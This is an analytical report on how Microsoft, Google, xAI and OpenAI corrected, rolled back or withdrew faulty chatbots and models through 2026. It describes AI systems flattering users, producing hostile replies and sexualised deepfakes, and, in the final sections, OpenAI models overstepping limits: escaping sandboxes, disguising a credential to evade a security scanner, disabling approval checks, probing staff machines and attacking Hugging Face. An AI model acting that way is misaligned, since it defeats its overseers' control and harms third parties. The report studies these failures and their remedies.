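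Meta also had little to lose by closing the demo, since Galactica was a side project and the company earned its money elsewhere. Withdrawing ChatGPT would have cost OpenAI far more, because language models were its main business and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

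## Observation: chatbots corrected while people used them

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot's repair worked only if the company keeps it online. Journalists and ordinary users kept testing Microsoft's Bing chat, Google's AI Overviews and xAI's Grok, and found new problems in each after the company had announced a correction.

### Bing chat, 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list, and more than a million tried the chatbot in two weeks, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*. Most of them liked it. But it could also insult a user's looks, threaten to ruin someone's reputation or compare a person to Hitler, NBC DFW reported. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The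 New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, an old code name for the product, and said it was in love with him.

Microsoft had already reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone.

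Both reasons make sense given how the product worked. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a longer account of its safety measures, explains that each time a user sent a message, Bing passed it to the model along with recent conversation, some search results and the "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for the system prompt. After an hour of strange conversation, much of the text the model received was strange, including its own earlier replies, and it continued in the same style.

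On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation, which cleared the history. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the limits by saying that most people found their answer within five turns. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or its rules, though Microsoft did not say whether a filter or a new instruction caused this.

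Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proudly told CBS News in *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours." He seems to have counted from Roose's conversation or the publicity about it. The cap came ten days after launch, and a couple of days after Microsoft had itself described the fault and told users that most of them wouldn't run into it. The cap also interrupted harmless long conversations. Lesley Stahl, the CBS interviewer, had used the chatbot before and after the change, and complained that it was no longer fun.

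Other users complained too, and Microsoft began loosening the cap the following Tuesday, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. In *The new Bing and Edge - Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it promised to bring back longer conversations. Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns on 8 March, when its vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that steady engineering progress was "giving us confidence to expand the testing", according to Digital Trends. Windows Central reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that the limit was 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day by 1 June.

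Loosening the cap on conversation length gave better evidence of a working repair than imposing it had. By June people could hold conversations twice as long as the ones that had first gone wrong. If the cap alone had been preventing the fault, hostile replies should have returned in large numbers. Microsoft had also made other changes, including tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. The tags would directly address the model's confusion about this. But the chatbot was no longer a novelty by then, and fewer people were probably spending two hours trying to provoke it.

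Hostile replies returned in February 2024, after Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis would cause them extreme pain, and asked it not to use any. Copilot used several, then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. When Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked whether he should "end it all", Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then said in the same reply that perhaps he didn't.

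Microsoft responded by strengthening its filters and blamed users who had crafted prompts to get round its safety systems. Fraser said he had done nothing sneaky. His account seems fairer than Microsoft's for his own question, which a person in real distress might type. The request about emojis looks more like a provocation, though a harmless one. A limit on turns could not have helped Fraser, because the answer went wrong halfway through a single reply. Microsoft had dealt with one cause of hostile replies in 2023, but at least one other remained.

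Microsoft also had some warning before the launch. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found a complaint dated 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum. A user in India, Deepa Gupta, wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and told him that nobody would believe him if he reported it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot of that name, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020.

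This weakens Microsoft's main argument for correcting the chatbot in public. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but keeping a product online only helps its makers learn about faults if someone reads the complaints. If Gupta's complaint is genuine, a public test had already revealed the fault and nobody had acted on it. The Microsoft representative who answered him apparently did not understand what he was describing.

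CBS News noted that Microsoft left this chatbot up, unlike Tay. Peter Lee had said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate abuse. In 2023 Smith said Roose had prompted the chatbot with "the kind of conversation that we did not anticipate", and treated this as a reason to add safeguards and keep the chatbot available. Microsoft no longer required itself to foresee how a conversation might go wrong, as long as it could respond quickly afterwards.

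By February 2023, Microsoft had better tools than it had in 2016, including the metaprompt and its classifiers. But the cap on turns, which did most to fix Bing's behavior, required no advance in AI, and Microsoft could have restricted Tay just as crudely in 2016. Bing's conversations were also private, like most of those with Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo. Microsoft badly wanted to take search users from Google, which had not yet released a chatbot to the public, and it added Bing's chatbot to its phone apps less than a week after imposing the cap.

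### Google's AI Overviews, 2024 to 2026

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that its Gemini models write and that appear above the ordinary search results. Google released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza or suggested eating rocks.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, replied on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, but that some of the odd answers were real. Overviews summarize web pages, and by her account most of the advice came from treating a forum joke as serious or misinterpreting a page, not from the model inventing it. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the question became famous, and one of the few pages about it was a copy of a satirical article.

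By then, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, so that they would produce no overview, and used less satire as source material. It relied less on users' posts where these might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question where they had not helped, and tightened the rules for health questions. These changes mostly affected when an overview appeared and which pages the model summarised. Google did not report retraining Gemini. Retraining would have taken longer and might not have helped, because a model that accurately summarises a bad page will still give bad advice.

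Reid also said that Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview, Search Engine Roundtable reported. An answer can be wrong without violating a content policy, so this figure is not an error rate. It is also based on unique queries, so a bad answer to a common question counts once, however many people read it.

Google did not consider withdrawing the feature. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argued that the company would slow down or reverse course only for its own benefit, not for the websites that depend on it for visitors. Google was already preparing to sell advertisements inside the overviews, so it would probably have kept a somewhat faulty product running whether or not it trusted its repairs.

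The glue error recurred within two weeks. In June 2024 The Verge asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza, and the overview gave a quantity based on news coverage of the original mistake. The question was leading, and few people would have acted on the answer. But it shows a weakness of correcting the sources, because publicity about an error puts new pages on the web that the model can then summarise.

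Errors about health matter more. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as a patient's age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease might wrongly think they were well. Google removed the overviews for some of these searches, but the newspaper then found that slightly different wordings still brought them up.

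Removing an answer this way is quick, but it only works for the exact words it covers. People can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways, and most of them will never see the newspaper's list. It is also a little discouraging that the subject was health, for which Google had announced extra protection in 2024. Overviews had spread to many more searches since then, so the total number of mistakes could rise without the rate rising. Neither the one-in-7-million figure nor a few striking examples shows whether the rate fell.

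### Grok and its instructions, 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately in an app, or get a public reply by mentioning its account in a post on X, Musk's social network. This public account makes Grok more like Tay than Bing chat was.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the account's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular reply on a political subject. xAI reversed it, and Grok was back to normal within about a day. The company did not name the person responsible.

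xAI's promises were more ambitious than the repair. Whoever made the edit had got round its review of prompt changes, so it would add checks to prevent employees from doing this again, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. SpaceDaily adds that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. There was some reason for doubt even then, because xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit for another incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

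Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update had reactivated old instructions that led Grok to repeat and amplify extremist posts by X users. The faulty code ran for 16 hours.

xAI tried several corrections on 8 July. It deleted posts and said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok could publish it. It also took out an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That evening it froze Grok's account on X, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately, as Storyboard18 reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist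 content*. This was a feature suspension, and a sensible one, because it stopped the public posts and left everyone else's use of Grok alone. Microsoft had no such option with Tay, which existed mainly as a public account.

xAI's promises in May did not prevent Grok's posts in July, perhaps partly because they addressed a different mistake. A check on employees who secretly edit the prompt may not catch an official software update that revives old instructions. The monitoring team is harder to excuse, because if people were watching Grok around the clock, they took most of a day to stop it from praising Hitler. That month, US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask which of the promised checks it had put in place. Senator Hickenlooper's office published the letter as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

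Accounts also differ on how deep the fault went. xAI described a problem in the code around the model, and if that were the only cause, removing the code would fix the fault completely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models are first trained on unfiltered internet text, and that xAI's changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic parts. Hall and xAI could both be right. The instructions set off the behaviour, but a few sentences could hardly have taught Grok antisemitic tropes that weren't already in its weights. On this view, another careless instruction could bring them out again.

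Governments reacted more sharply to Grok's insults than they had to Bing's. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and its offensive remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, according to Maginative.

### Grok and sexualised images, 2026

In late 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. By early January it was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to researchers cited by Nolan (2026). Some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

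X first warned users that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This meant that fewer people could make the images and that those who did were easier to identify, but it did not change which images Grok would produce. The restriction did not apply to the separate Grok app, where non-paying users reported that they could still make sexualised images of women and children, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*.

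A stronger correction followed on 14 January. In an announcement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, xAI said "technological measures" now prevented the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing, even for paying users. xAI also said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

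Musk invited people on X to try to break Grok's image moderation. The Verge soon found that people with free accounts in the United Kingdom, one of the blocked countries, could still use X's apps and websites to undress real women in pictures, as TechSpot reported.

Nine Reuters reporters retested Grok with a series of prompts and described the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They often told the chatbot that the person in the photograph had not consented. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the picture. Five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), according to Malwarebytes.

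The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance, since each round had only about 50 prompts. The testers were also trying to get bad results, so the rates do not measure how often Grok produced such images for everyone else. But the January announcement had concerned exactly this kind of request, so compliance with two-thirds of them is a poor result for a correction. The new curbs covered Grok's public output, and the chatbot itself had evidently changed much less.

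The leading chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar prompts from Reuters, so xAI could have done much better with the techniques of the time. It seems to have been partly unwilling to. Grok had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, and a company that sells sexual images as a feature has to distinguish acceptable images from unacceptable ones much more finely than a company that refuses them all. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports a stronger accusation by the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who argue in lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026 that Musk's companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. If they are right, the images were a predictable result of xAI's design, and a filter added afterwards had to counteract the rest of the product.

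In June 2026, months after xAI's pledge, an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the Reuters test, since a site can host old images after its model has stopped making new ones. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Her request suggests she doubted that xAI would keep its corrections in place voluntarily.

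Regulators moved much more slowly than xAI's engineers. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom welcomed the restrictions of 14 January but kept the investigation open. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, nearly a year after the deepfakes peaked. Vergnolle doubts that a lack of new rules was the main problem. She argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which already required large platforms to assess and reduce such risks, should have helped to prevent the scandal, and that the Commission's investigation will test whether the Commission can enforce the law.

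Slow enforcement and xAI's quick, partial corrections probably made it easier to keep Grok online. The company could show regulators these corrections within days, while outsiders needed weeks of testing to find out how little had changed.

### Recurrence as a measure

Microsoft, Google and xAI each changed the outer layers of a product within hours or days. Speed is a poor measure of whether a correction worked, because it depends heavily on when the company starts counting, as with Smith's 24 hours, and because a company can make an ineffective change as quickly as an effective one. Recurrence, the return of the same kind of fault after the company has announced a correction, is a better measure because it concerns what users went on to experience.

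Whether a fault recurred after correction depends on what counts as the same fault. Grok's posts in May and July 2025 were about different subjects, but both came from instructions that xAI had failed to check properly. If faults are classified by cause, this one returned in less than eight weeks. Classifying by cause is more useful for judging a developer, because the next failure will usually be about a different subject. It is also harder, because outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own explanation.

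Counting news reports can make a fault look more or less common than it is. A famous fault attracts people who try to reproduce it, so it may seem to return often even if it has become rare. After a few months they lose interest, and a fault that remains can seem fixed. ChatGPT and its competitors also gained hundreds of millions of users in these years, and a product with ten times as many users will produce more bad answers even if each answer is somewhat less likely to be bad.

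A fairer test would give a product the same prompts before the correction, just after it and after each later update, along with reworded versions the developer has not seen. The original prompts would show whether the correction lasted, and the reworded ones whether it covered more than the examples in the news. Reuters came closest, but it ran both of its rounds after the new curbs and only five days apart. Nobody outside Microsoft or Google seems to have published anything similar for Bing chat or AI Overviews.

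On the available evidence, Microsoft's correction of Bing chat was the most successful. The company was able to raise its cap sixfold, and the next widely reported problem came a year later and was of a different kind. Google's changes probably removed many absurd answers, but the health searches suggest that it was still correcting some faults one search wording at a time. xAI did worst, at least with images, where the fault hardly went away.

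None of the three companies withdrew its product when the faults returned. Microsoft added filters to Copilot, Google removed a few more overviews, and xAI kept selling subscriptions to Grok. If they had kept their chatbots online mainly because they trusted their corrections to last, the recurrences should have made at least one of them reconsider.

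## Observation: rollbacks and suspended features

A company that can't repair a fault quickly can remove the part that causes it and leave the rest of the product running. OpenAI did this in April 2025 by restoring an older version of GPT-4o, and Google did it in February 2024 by turning off Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Both companies acted quickly, without needing to know how to fix the fault.

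### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT soon began praising almost anything. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it called one user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. It complimented another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions, on their clarity and self-trust.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It had wanted the model to make better use of feedback, fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

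An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the candid reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes such replies more common even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

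OpenAI's trial with a small number of users was badly suited to catching this. In such trials, the company measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the product. It had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result was almost guaranteed and was weak evidence that the replies were honest.

The expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, had a better chance of catching the sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and some of them worried more about the model's changed tone and style. Their complaint was vague, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". It did have a written standard to test against. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide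 to how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI watched the new version for two days, then edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began the rollback on Monday. It spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. By late Tuesday every user had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

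OpenAI replaced the model even though the new prompt was already helping, which suggests that it didn't trust the prompt as a lasting fix. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users hours after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt to reliably steer subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully, and that the company was relying more on changes in training. Those changes were not ready. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, said the company was still testing fixes.

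The rollback is evidence that OpenAI trusted the old version more than the new one, but not that OpenAI could repair the new one. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI knew roughly what they complained about with the old version. A developer can reasonably choose a model with familiar faults over one with unfamiliar faults, even if it doesn't know how to correct either.

The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, reported that the March version OpenAI went back to "remained sycophantic". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the company knew that the problem was older than the update it was removing. Another sign came in March, when Altman and his colleagues received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when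 ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

Outsiders soon began checking the restored version. A CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that there might be ways to explore the idea metaphorically, but that no evidence supported it literally. The answer was reasonable, if a little eager to please, but one reply isn't enough to tell how often the model flattered people.

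On 8 May, Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The question matters because OpenAI was now promising such tests, and promising to block launches over faults in behaviour. If the March version was already sycophantic, an update could flatter people just as much and still pass a test that only compared it with the version before.

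OpenAI could reverse the April update with little disruption because people had used it for only a few days. Some had enjoyed its enthusiasm and emojis, but hardly anyone had come to depend on them.

### Removing a model people were attached to

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Most users lost access to the model, and many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

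*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Many objected to having no choice. Lai calls this a key catalyst of the protest, but the study measured only which complaints appeared together, so it can't show causation. The posts show why some people were upset, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't be used to estimate how many users felt the same way.

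GPT-5 seems to have fixed the problem better than the rollback did. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 by having a third model, Kimi K2, play a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or grand scientific ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every reply for faults such as flattery, escalation and treating a delusion as true. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The graders agreed only moderately, but the gap is large. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back.

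Many people who missed GPT-4o had valued the same warmth and reassurance that made it risky for others. One subscriber, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Lawyers for other users and their families blamed it for deaths and breakdowns, and by early February 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 such lawsuits against OpenAI. A victims' group said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. The model would account for many of these cases even if it were no riskier than others, because most ChatGPT users had been talking to it for over a year.

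In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This compromise withdrew GPT-4o from the conversations where it seemed most dangerous and left it available for the rest. It was sensible, but to someone who valued the model mainly for emotional conversations, the change must have felt much like losing it. In a public Q&A in late October, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

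The promise lasted about three months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Journal's sources gave another reason, saying that officials had described the model's potential for harm in internal meetings as difficult to contain. Both reasons are believable, but usage was low partly because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

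If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had spent nine months correcting GPT-4o and still did not trust the corrections enough to keep the model. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

The second removal also upset many users, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against it. A former family therapist who had grown close to her own GPT-4o persona warned that losing the model could put some users' lives at risk. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time and published a page acknowledging that the change might be upsetting. Microsoft had faced no similar reaction when it shut down Tay, which almost nobody had known for more than a day.

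Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could do so legally and fairly easily because OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API. But using the model through the API may have been worse for a vulnerable person. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred people to outside help 40 times as often. The safeguards around the chat product probably explain much of the difference, and some of the chat replies may have come from another model after OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations. The researchers also got opposite behaviour when they tested the same API endpoint two months apart.

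OpenAI is closing this route gradually. Four days after the retirement, it removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's but kept older ones. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o is due to leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027, almost 21 months after the rollback.

The campaign has continued. In October 2026 one supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). This would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model, but OpenAI could not correct the released copies. It is unlikely to accept that, having found the model hard to contain on its own servers.

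### Gemini's images of people

Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks users had got it to draw Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and were complaining that it refused to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Users could still chat with Gemini and generate other images.

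The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on.

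Google could have simply removed the tuning for variety, but then the football players might all have looked alike again, and Google had added the tuning to prevent that. A good correction had to distinguish requests such as "a footballer" from requests such as "a German soldier in 1943", across every period and culture that users might mention. It also had to make the model less cautious without letting through violent or sexual images.

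About six months after suspending the feature, in late August 2024, Google began to bring back images of people in an early, English-only version for paying subscribers. Google's *New in Gemini* credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and exercises in which testers tried to make the feature fail. Gemini had also moved from Imagen 2 to Imagen 3, and Google still did not allow pictures of children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) noted that free users were still waiting in October. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that they began to get the feature later.

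Such a long suspension suggests that Google had no quick correction it trusted. If a new instruction or filter had been good enough, Google could have tried it in March with a few thousand users. Google eventually released a different model with restrictions, so its success, like GPT-5's, is not evidence that the original could have been repaired.

But Google may also have been in no hurry. It was already working on a successor to Imagen 2, and may not have thought it worth repairing a model it was about to replace. The feature was only three weeks old, so few people relied on it, and switching it off more or less returned Gemini to what it had been in January. Another embarrassing picture would have been news around the world. With so little to gain from an early return, Google might have waited even if it thought a quick correction would probably work. Two years later, when Grok produced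 sexualised images of real people, xAI had more to lose from switching the feature off, and restricted it instead.

Google's behaviour that spring supports this more modest reading. In May 2024, while Gemini's images of people were still switched off, Google corrected AI Overviews in place after the advice about glue and rocks. It is unlikely to have had much less confidence in its engineers for one product than for the other. But it could turn off overviews for particular kinds of question and show ordinary search results instead, while search results could not replace a picture of a Viking that someone had asked Gemini to make.

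## Observation: models paused, locked away or cancelled in 2026

Bing chat, GPT-4o and Gemini's image generator all went wrong in public. By 2026 OpenAI was also finding serious faults during internal deployment, when a company's own staff and systems use a model before its release or with no release planned. That year it paused one internal model, locked another away and cancelled the release of a third.

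### A long-running model paused and restored

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it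 was working in, and then published its entry.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was testing the model. By then a pause could not undo the leak, though the leaked method was only a better way to train small models.

On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so.

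OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, so it paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long jobs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The most important addition was probably a monitor that reviews the whole course of a job and can pause it until the user has checked it. Reviewing the whole job matters because ordinary actions, such as opening a file, copying it and sending it to someone, can together amount to a leak.

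OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay was a sensible test, but OpenAI published no figures for it. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so a replay could go well by chance. More seriously, OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these same failures in mind, so the replay showed much less about how they would handle new failures.

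OpenAI described three of the actions that the safeguards missed. The model unnecessarily started a second coding session with the usual approval checks switched off. It explored other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. When its own commands froze, it issued one that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. That command did no harm because it timed out. Calling the command low-severity seems a little generous, even though it could only have damaged one machine.

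Still, OpenAI withdrew this model and was willing to bring it back soon afterwards, so withdrawing a model doesn't always mean that the company has given up on repairing it. The pause also caused little disruption, because only a few employees lost access.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the restored model on 20 July. The same day, its investigators found evidence linking OpenAI models to an attack on Hugging Face. During an internal test of their hacking skills earlier that month, the models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

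An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, played a smaller part. The new monitor for long jobs was not running during the test, so the incident is not evidence that the monitor failed, but it does show that a safeguard helps little if the developer leaves it out of the most dangerous experiments.

OpenAI had already tried a narrower correction. According to its technical report on the incident, agents (models working on tasks with tools) caused an outage in an internal service on 4 July. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The repair had closed one route without changing the models' tendency to look for others.

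One team had already noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and on 27 June the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop a test in which agents were misbehaving. OpenAI later accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of these warnings. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false.

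After 20 July OpenAI was much stricter. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company needed more than a week to find every version running on its own computers, and shut down the last one, an overlooked checkpoint (saved version) from the same family, on 29 July.

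OpenAI did not say it had destroyed the weights, and its technical report allows for restarting models under tighter restrictions. But it did not repair this model and return it to staff within weeks, as it had with the long-running model. One likely reason is that training had reinforced the model's cheating, which closing a hole in the sandbox would not undo. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

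OpenAI also had little reason to attempt a repair. It had first called the model "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never intended to release it. By locking the model away, OpenAI lost a research tool but no sales, and it needed to preserve evidence for an investigation. The decision therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI doubted it could repair the model, though it may have had such doubts.

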